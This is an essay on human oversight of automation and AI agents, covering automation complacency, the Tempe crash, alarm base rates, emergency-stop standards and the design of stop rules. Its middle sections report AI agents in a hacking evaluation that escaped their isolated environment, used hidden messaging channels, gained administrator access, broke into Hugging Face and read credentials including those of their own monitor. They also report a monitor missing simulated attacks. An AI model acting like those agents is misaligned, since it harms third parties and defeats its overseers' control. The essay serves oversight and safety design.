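Manual skill fades without use. An experienced process operator changes a setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After years of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. The operator also finds it harder to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

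Operators who rely on automation also lose knowledge of the process, because people remember what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They forget what they are taught in a classroom if they don't practice it. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

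Fifth, an operator needs time to build an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a person who must take over at once doesn't have that time. Twelve years later, Endsley and Kiris measured this effect.

A person cannot properly check a computer that decides faster and uses more information than people can. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." The supervisor can only judge whether the computer's decisions look broadly acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the supervisor and the computer disagree.

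Bainbridge therefore concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Their operators lose everyday practice, so the employer has to supply it artificially.

The third premise had the weakest support, because the studies Bainbridge cites compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones and do not show that the same person gets worse after years of monitoring. The argument also applies less where shutdown is simple and cheap, since Bainbridge recommends doing it automatically in those cases. The difficulty is greatest with something like an aircraft in flight, which somebody has to keep flying. Stopping an AI agent usually takes no manual skill, so the third premise hardly matters there. The fourth and fifth still matter, because the supervisor has to understand the work well enough to see that it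 should stop, and then deal with whatever the agent left half finished.

Airline pilots are a good test because they hand over most of each flight to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

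Bainbridge was therefore closer to right about knowledge than about manual skill, at least for these pilots. The sample was small, and a single round of tests cannot show how good each pilot used to be. All of them had also learned to fly by hand before they learned to supervise, so the study provides little evidence about people who never did the work themselves. Other industries have the same problem. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, found that the ironies remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable.

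### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it as the human on the loop. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and footage from an inward-facing camera.

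| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", predicting that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the classification to "bicycle" | Looking down |
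| 1.5 | Changes it to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and withholds braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

The system detected the pedestrian in plenty of time but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to someone away from a crosswalk.

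Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. If its permitted braking could not prevent the collision after that second, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact. The design therefore depended on the operator having already seen the danger.

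An attentive operator probably would have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that such a person would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time. But this operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers a third of a mile in that time. The operators in Hart's drone simulation looked away even more, but this was less dangerous because their vehicles moved slowly.

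About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert that it was about to hand back control, and the operator took control three seconds later. The operator could therefore take over promptly when warned, but in the crash the warning came a fifth of a second before impact.

The NTSB called the prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This is plausible but hard to establish for one person. Company policy banned phone use, but phone records show a television programme streaming throughout the trip, so the operator's attention did not simply fade during the drive. The operator told investigators that the car's tablet was the distraction, but its data show no interaction at the time. Still, experience could have made using the phone seem safe, since the operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000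 times.

Uber had also weakened its supervision. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, reasoning that a new tablet made recording easier and that the change would let it put more cars on the road. This removed a second observer, who would also have noticed a television programme playing in the car. The inward-facing cameras could have revealed the phone use, but supervisors seldom reviewed the footage, though they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

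During autonomous driving, Uber also switched off the automatic emergency braking fitted by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber trained its operators to intervene. The programme lasted at least three weeks and included a closed course where motorised dummies played pedestrians, so that trainees learned to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks. The operators had therefore practised for an emergency very similar to this one, but the practice did not help because the operator was looking at a phone.

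When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited its speed to 25 miles per hour. A new camera system alerted operators if they looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also left Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay. Most of these changes wisely protect against lapses in the operator's attention instead of relying on the operator to stay alert.

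### People overseeing AI

Complacency also appears in recent work on coding agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an agent. The agent wrote correct code on some tasks, and on others introduced either a defect that made the automated checks fail or a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted defects when a check failed, but they often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident.

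Most participants who missed a silent defect did some checking. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed it, and others never produced the evidence they needed. Both groups resemble Parasuraman's complacent monitors, except that they did check, though in the wrong way. A third group had evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it, which is closer to automation bias. The study did not test the out-of-the-loop problem, because no one had to take over a half-finished task under time pressure.

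Every participant encountered defective code within one session, which is probably more often than a good agent produces it in ordinary use. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so developers at work may do worse at catching defects than these participants did. But developers also know their own code and have to deal with its bugs.

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, whose accounts closely match the older research. One checked the system's work at first but stopped after seeing that it was good: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. A third said that their coding skills were "getting rusty". Some had knowingly decided that the task did not deserve more effort. Others realized only afterwards that they had put in too little, as when one found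 that an article cited by an AI did not exist.

Experienced programmers have similar worries. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 users of coding agents, of whom 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the codebase. All but one had at least eight years of programming experience, so they can still draw on skills they built by writing code by hand, like the first generation of plant operators that Bainbridge described. The survey recorded their worries but did not measure whether anyone's understanding had declined.

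*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) directly measured doctors' skill at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Doctors who get used to highlighted images may search less actively without them. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall.

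Bainbridge's sixth premise, that a person cannot properly check a faster machine, now applies to the volume of AI output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that this volume could overwhelm human oversight long before any of the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. It calls approval without comprehension "meaningless". This goes too far, because a reviewer can reject bad code that fails a test without understanding the code. But a reviewer who relies on tests alone will approve defects that the tests miss.

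### What reduces these effects

A brief return to manual work can improve how well people monitor automation afterwards. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy used much the same flight simulation as in 1993. Everyone was poor at detecting automation failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards they detected significantly more of its failures than participants whose automation had stayed on throughout.

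In adaptive automation, control of a task shifts between person and machine. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, a report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, described it as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A developer who uses a coding agent could do the same by occasionally writing a change without it. Nobody has yet shown that ten minutes of this would improve a developer's review of the agent's code.

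Variable reliability also worked in 1993, but no responsible company would make a good system worse to keep its supervisors alert. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting the computer, and might then do the work themselves as well as check the machine. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to keep operators from switching the process to manual. Inserted test faults, like the fake weapons in airport screening, avoid some of this danger because they are not the system's own errors.

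Keeping people more involved does not always help. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested 30 people on a simulated control task, comparing many ways of dividing the work between a person and a computer. During normal operation, performance was best when the computer carried out the actions, but people recovered worse from automation failures if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Performance was worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. People had better situation awareness when the choice among options was automated, perhaps because this reduced their workload. A designer therefore has to decide which part of the work the supervisor should keep, and test that choice under automation failure.

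Developers already do some of the work themselves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that their oversight begins when they configure an agent and plan its task, and continues as they verify the results. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 respondents wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which agents performed better with a person steering them than alone. This is a good reason to involve people, but it does not show whether they would notice a rare, serious failure.

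Displays can help with the out-of-the-loop problem by showing the system's current goal and what normal behaviour looks like. Bainbridge warned, however, that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so the system should also report unusual corrections and "fail obviously". In Tempe, the car's software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian without telling the operator. A warning after the second or third change might have given the operator seconds to respond, whereas an extra panel would not have helped because the operator would have had to look at it. Such a warning would also have caused more false alarms.

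Carmakers mostly rely on warnings. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, describe Tesla's system at the time, which first displayed a message to hold the wheel and then went through five further stages, ending with hazard lights after 37 seconds. It inferred attention mainly from the driver's hands on the wheel, but a driver can hold the wheel while thinking about something else. In their survey of influential research on supervising automation, around 70% or more of the studies recommended supporting the supervisor's thinking or making better use of information in the surroundings. About half recommended training, selection or other ways of conditioning behaviour, and about half recommended automating less of the time or fewer functions. Fewer than 5% recommended avoiding the supervisory role altogether. One exception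 is a group led by Victoria Banks, which filmed people using Tesla's Autopilot on real roads, saw signs of complacency and argued that a person should either drive or not be responsible for driving.

Bainbridge pointed out that training is limited because a simulator can reproduce only the faults its designers have thought of. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, so operators have to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. The alternative is to give operators unfamiliar problems and teach general strategies for solving them with the information available.

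## Why an alarm does not always lead to a stop

With an alarm, software does the tedious work of watching for a rare event, and the person only has to respond. But the software makes mistakes, and when real trouble is rare enough, most of its alarms are false. Even when an alarm is true, someone has to judge it, decide to stop the system, carry out the stop and confirm that it worked.

### How many alarms are real

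Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions, of which 100 are dangerous. Its monitor flags 90% of the dangerous sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. Staff therefore receive 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct.

The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of sessions that are dangerous, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table changes one number at a time.

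| Monitor | Alerts per million sessions | Real alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Hit rate raised to 99% | 10,098 | 99 | 1.0% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 1,090 | 90 | 8.3% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.01% | 190 | 90 | 47% |

Staff can trust an alert much more if the monitor raises fewer false alarms, but only slightly more if it catches more of the dangerous sessions. Monitoring a riskier group of sessions also makes alerts more trustworthy. If 1 session in 100 is dangerous, 48% of the original monitor's alerts are real.

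A company can also check each alert with a slower monitor that costs more to run before calling a person. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company does this. Cheap detectors run on every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If a second check in the example passed 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, staff would receive 181 alerts, 81 of them real, but the system would miss 19 dangerous sessions instead of 10. These figures assume that the two checks' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful if both are AI models reading the same record.

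A 90% hit rate may also be an overestimate. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test that Anthropic ran on its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Anthropic put 40 simulated attacks through the monitor ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. Running it again would therefore not help with those 20. However, Anthropic had designed the attacks specially, and ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to spot.

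### Crying wolf

If each of the 10,089 alerts takes half an hour to investigate, the staff spend about 56 hours for every dangerous session they find. Someone who dismisses every alert unread is right 99% of the time. People who have learned this respond late or not at all, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. In signal detection terms, they have raised their criterion for believing an alert.

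In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. This is a poor strategy if a missed alarm is much worse than a wasted check, because it is then better to check every alarm, even when only a quarter are real.

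The effect is weaker in some real jobs. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts that warned American air-traffic controllers of a possible collision, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they were ignoring true ones or responding more slowly. Often a controller had already turned one of the aircraft before the alert sounded.

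Those air traffic controllers could check an alert by looking at two aircraft on a screen they were already watching. A person woken by an alert about an AI agent may have to read hours of logs, so false alarms are more likely to lead them to ignore a real one. Attaching the suspicious action and the agent's instructions to each alert would make it easier to check, even if just as many alerts were false.

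### Alarm floods

Oil refineries and chemical plants had this problem long before AI companies did. On 24 July 1994, an explosion hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before the explosion. Plants had added thousands of alarms because they became cheap to add once computers replaced panels of lamps.

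The process industry's main alarm standard, ISA-18.2, reserves the word "alarm" for a condition that requires a timely response from the operator. If the operator doesn't need to act, the plant should log the event instead. The standard also gives rough limits on how many alarms one person can handle.

| Measure, per operator | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Likely to be acceptable | About 150 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes |
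| Most that is manageable | About 300 a day, or two every ten minutes |
| Alarm flood | More than ten in ten minutes |
| Time spent in flood | Less than 1% |
| Share of alarms with the highest priority | About 5% |

If the two operators at Milford Haven had split the alarms evenly, each would have received over 120 in ten minutes, about twelve times the flood threshold.

The daily limits for plant alarms are too high for AI agent alerts, because an operator can answer many plant alarms in a minute or two. If each agent alert takes half an hour to review, an operator can handle 16 in an eight-hour shift. Reviewing the alerts from the monitor in the example would take more than 600 such shifts per million sessions.

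An average also hides the worst moments. One fault in a plant can set off dozens of alarms as its effects spread, so operators get the most alarms when they have the least time to read them. Plants therefore suppress alarms that merely follow from another one. Combining signals can also help with detection. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, uses AI to separate real signals from "the daily noise" in its security data, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It discovered a break-in in July 2026 by connecting several of those signals.

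### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had given them difficult hacking exercises in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had also switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the exercises. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives enough dates and times to show where the company's response was slow.

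OpenAI had several chances to act before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation and found the message channel. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

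The agents continued for another week, until their activity overloaded an internal software service late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. They opened a security incident, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt the service with the known weakness fixed. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

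By the next day the agents were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July and ran their own commands on 41 of its servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July another security alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, just after five on a Sunday morning at its San Francisco base. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37 UTC. In the meantime, the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July OpenAI linked its investigation to the break-in at Hugging Face.

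Completing the shutdown took much longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of models mainly responsible. Six days later, they found one more copy, with little traffic, and shut it down too.

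| Delay | Length | Step of a stop |
|---|---|---|
| From the alert on 27 June to the incident on 5 July | 8 days | Judge and decide |
| From the restart on 7 July to the alert on 19 July | 12 days | Notice |
| From the alert at 12:03 to the first stops at 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Judge, decide and carry out |
| From the first stops to the shutdown of the last known copy on 29 July | 10 days | Carry out and confirm |

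The first delay is the most revealing because a person had investigated the alert and correctly identified its source. OpenAI has not published the reasoning behind the advice. One likely explanation is that a hacking evaluation is supposed to produce hacking, so suspicious activity could be taken as part of the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood even the break-in "primarily as a security issue". People who see a security issue look for the vulnerability and fix it, but they are less likely to ask why the agents exploited it or whether they will look for another.

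The same thinking led to the restart on 7 July. OpenAI had stopped the agents' access and fixed the weakness it knew about, but the agents found others. The team in May had seen some of the agents' messages to each other, and the responders on 27 June had found the channel, but the leaders handling the incident did not know how significant the messages were. If those leaders had put the three observations together, they would have had good reason to keep the evaluations off.

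Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, emphasises the missed opportunity to stop on 27 June. Stopping then would have prevented a week of unauthorised activity inside OpenAI. It might not have protected Hugging Face, since the interruption on 5 July didn't. A stop on either date would have protected Hugging Face only if OpenAI had also required an explanation of the agents' behaviour before restarting.

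Nobody received an alert that could have led to a stop during the twelve days after the restart. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, but they did not cover these evaluations. The company calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

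### The thirty-minute rule

OpenAI announced a new rule on 18 August. When its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The work should now stop unless someone can show that it is safe to continue, whereas before it continued unless someone was convinced that it should stop. This mainly fixes the decision step, because a responder who is still unsure after half an hour no longer has to make a case for stopping or find a manager who will.

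Under the new rule, the responders should have paused the evaluation on 27 June, because they had confirmed that agents were using an unapproved channel and so could not have called the alert false. On 19 July, a pause at 12:33 would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But both alerts came from conventional security tools, and OpenAI announced the rule for its AI-based monitoring. According to the technical report, planned triggers would also cover other security signals.

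The rule helps less with responders' judgement. Thirty minutes is not long to read a long agent session, and responders who are reluctant to pause can now avoid doing so by calling the alert false. OpenAI could check for this by having a second team review a sample of dismissed alerts. The rule also does not apply to problems the monitor misses or ranks as less severe.

A rule that relies on people to act fails if nobody answers the page. OpenAI said in August that it was building infrastructure to terminate evaluations automatically if the people paged do not respond within a short period. Like the automatic brake in a train cab, this would help when someone is asleep or has no phone signal, but not when someone wakes up, acknowledges the page and makes the wrong decision. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the eventual goal as "fully autonomous shutdown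 procedures for severe issues", which would remove the person from the decision.

OpenAI has since worked on how to carry out a stop. On 9 November it introduced Control Room, which it describes on its *Safety* news page as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the company now halts work automatically if its monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and for research workloads it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

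OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding a problem, and then allows 30 minutes to judge it. Carrying out the stop takes another 35 seconds, about 1% of the total, so a faster stop mechanism would save almost no time. Faster alerts and judgements could help a lot, because the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several clusters of its servers.

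The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. Each false alert that the teams cannot dismiss in time also interrupts work, and an automatic termination may destroy progress that a pause would have kept. These drawbacks look modest compared with the consequences of stopping late. Experts consulted for *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the incident alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the incident and partly because its next model was so good at hacking.

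### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Thirty minutes would be far too long for some systems. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest American stock traders, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, described the morning's events in an October 2013 order against the company.

A technician had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. Customer orders reactivated an old function on the eighth, which kept sending orders to the market without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. Knight made about four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

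From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. By the process industry's definition, they were log entries, even though this time they required a response.

Knight also had a dashboard that displayed the firm's positions but raised no automatic alerts. It did not show the limits on those positions, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so its information was least reliable when the watcher most needed it.

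Once trading had begun, Knight's staff knew that something was wrong but not what, and they tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight had no procedures for responding to such an incident.

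OpenAI's responders identified the source of the problem on 27 June and chose not to stop. Knight's staff probably wanted to end the trading from the start, but they tried to diagnose the fault first. If the loss had built up evenly, a 30-minute limit would still have allowed about $300 million of it. A trading firm needs an automatic limit that blocks new orders in seconds, and staff can diagnose the fault afterwards.

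### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

Stopping a system before investigating the alarm works well for a trading system, which does no further damage once it stops sending orders, but less well for a car in traffic. On 20 December 2025, a power failure across much of San Francisco put out traffic lights, and a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street and blocked other vehicles.

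Waymo explained in a post a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the blackout. Before proceeding, however, a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm what it has detected. The blackout caused so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood waiting for answers. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over.

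A surge in requests can quickly overwhelm the people who answer them. Suppose 50 remote workers can each answer 60 requests an hour, or 3,000 in total. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, they are busy a third of the time, and the company might reasonably think it has too many workers. If a blackout makes each car send five, 5,000 requests arrive every hour, and the backlog grows by 2,000 an hour. The 50 workers could not clear it, however alert or well practiced they were.

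Staffing for average demand assumes that machines run into trouble independently. Machines running the same software in the same city do not, and neither do a thousand copies of one AI model. If a fault made hundreds of OpenAI's evaluations trigger severe alerts together, its teams could not investigate each one within 30 minutes, so under the rule they would have to pause nearly all of them. That would be safe, since an evaluation can wait, but expensive.

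Waymo's remote workers were in the loop for these decisions. This prevented the cars from driving through a junction they had misread, but it meant that they blocked the junction. The company said it would give the cars information about power failures so that they could proceed more decisively. This would reduce the number of questions sent to remote workers, instead of relying only on more people to answer them. The change is sensible if the cars are usually right, as the 7,000 crossings suggest, but it removes a human check in unusual conditions.

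### Why people hesitate

A responder who has time, information and a working stop button may still not press it, most obviously because of production pressure. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried in Business Standard, reports that two employees told executives months before the break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues (The Straits Times, 2026, under the same headline).

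Nobody has shown that this pressure influenced the on-call staff on 27 June. But staff usually know what their managers want without asking. If they know that executives have already put the schedule ahead of a written warning, they will expect little thanks for halting a test over a strange alert.

When it is unclear who has the authority to stop a run, each person can reasonably believe that the decision belongs to someone else, which makes it easier to do nothing. Security staff may think that only the researchers can judge the experiment, while the researchers may assume that security would have stopped it if it were dangerous. According to the technical report, the on-call staff "advised" that a stop was not required, but it is unclear who would have made the decision if they had advised stopping. OpenAI has since promised to set out who can stop a run and who can approve restarting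 it.

People also worry about stopping something that turns out to be harmless. The cost of a needless stop is immediate and has the responder's name on it. If a stop prevents a disaster, nobody sees the disaster, and it can look just like a needless one. The organisation faces a different calculation. It should pause whenever:

chance that the alert is real × harm prevented > chance that it is false × cost of a needless pause

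The original monitor produces 111 false alerts for every real one. Pausing on every alert is still worthwhile if the harm prevented is more than 111 times the cost of a needless pause. If a pause costs $1,000 in lost computing time, the harm would have to exceed $111,000, as the harm from a break-in at another company easily would. If a pause costs $1 million, the company needs better alerts first. If pauses cost less, for example because work is saved and can resume where it stopped, it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

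Continuing after an alarm is easier to justify when stopping is itself dangerous, as holding fire could be for a Patriot crew. OpenAI's responders did not have that justification, because delaying an evaluation until Monday would not hurt anyone.

### Stop-work authority

Construction, oil and other dangerous industries try to overcome this hesitation with stop-work authority, a rule that lets any worker, whatever their rank, halt a job that looks unsafe without being punished for it. In 2013, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US offshore regulator made such a programme compulsory for oil and gas companies on the outer continental shelf. Anyone who sees an imminent danger can stop the work, and the others must comply at once. Work resumes only when a designated person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger has passed.

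This makes stopping easier than restarting, which is appropriate when a needless stop does less harm than an accident. At OpenAI in July, this arrangement would have let any responder order the pause, but required a named person to explain the agents' behaviour before approving the restart on 7 July.

There is little evidence that stop-work authority prevents accidents. Companies usually introduce it along with other safety measures, and a count of stops does not show how many were necessary. The title of a 2018 study by David Weber and colleagues quotes a common objection: "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done."

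Aviation is a better test of whether people use such authority. If an airliner is too fast, too high or badly lined up as it nears the runway, airline rules generally require the crew to break off the landing and try again. The pilots have clear authority, explicit criteria and a manoeuvre they have practised. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation found that crews break off only about 3% of these unstable approaches. Most of the others end in a safe landing, so pilots learn that continuing is fine. An on-call engineer who lets strange agent behaviour continue will usually learn the same thing.

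Stopping can become routine, as it has in Toyota's factories. A worker who notices a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader. If they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area, the line stops. OpenAI's rule follows the same logic but allows thirty minutes instead of about one. Toyota's workers pull the cord many times a day, and most pulls do not stop the line. Leaders are supposed to thank workers for pulling the cord.

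In 1984 Toyota brought this system to NUMMI, its joint factory with General Motors in California. John Shook, who worked for Toyota on the project, wrote in 2010 that the plant went from GM's worst quality to its best within a year, with largely the same workers. Toyota also changed much else at the plant, including training and the way managers treated staff, so the cord can't explain all of the improvement. But the case suggests that people who rarely stopped the line under one management will do so under another if stopping is easy and happens often enough to feel normal.

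## What an emergency stop has to do

A Toyota worker can pull the cord without first working out what will happen to the rest of the line. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, likewise requires that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing a stop button. The designer therefore has to weigh them in advance and make sure that stopping creates no new danger, whatever the machine is doing.

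ISO 13850 defines an emergency stop as a function that a person triggers with a single action to prevent or reduce harm to people, the machine or the work in progress. The stop must always be available and override every other function, but it must not impair other protection such as fire suppression. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart it.

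ISO treats the emergency stop as a backup that cannot replace guards and other safeguards. The European Union does the same in its new machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, and also tells designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A manufacturer therefore could not make up for a poor stop by asking someone to watch the machine all day.

### Different ways of stopping

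IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Schneider Electric, which makes such equipment, defines them by what happens to the power.

| Stop category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately, and the machine coasts to a halt |
| 1 | The machine brings itself to a halt under power, and then the power goes off |
| 2 | The machine brings itself to a halt under power, and the power stays on |

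An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, chosen based on a risk assessment, according to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL. A heavy saw blade might spin for a minute after losing power, but its motor could brake it in two seconds, which favours category 1. However, category 1 relies on the controls to do the braking, so category 0 is safer if the controls may have failed. Category 2 is unsuitable for emergencies because a fault could set the machine moving again.

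A normal shutdown also ends with the machine off, but it can wait until the machine finishes its current task. A pause leaves the system ready to continue, as in category 2. A rollback restores an earlier version of software or data and doesn't have to stop anything. Knight Capital's staff rolled back seven servers while the firm was still trading, which made its losses worse.

An automatic trip stops the system when a sensor detects a problem, without anyone pressing a button. Robot arms from Universal Robots have both kinds of stop. The red button triggers a category 1 stop. Walking through a light curtain, a row of beams around the robot, triggers a category 2 stop, after which the robot can resume by itself. An automatic trip does not need an attentive person, but it responds only to conditions that its designers anticipated. A person with a button can also stop the robot because something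 looks odd.

### Safe states and dead-man's devices

Turning everything off is not always safe. Some machine tools hold metal in place with a magnetic chuck. If the emergency stop cut power to the magnet, the metal could fly across the workshop, so ISO notes that the chuck may have to stay on. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction ends, so its safe state includes working cooling pumps. An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state until it lands.

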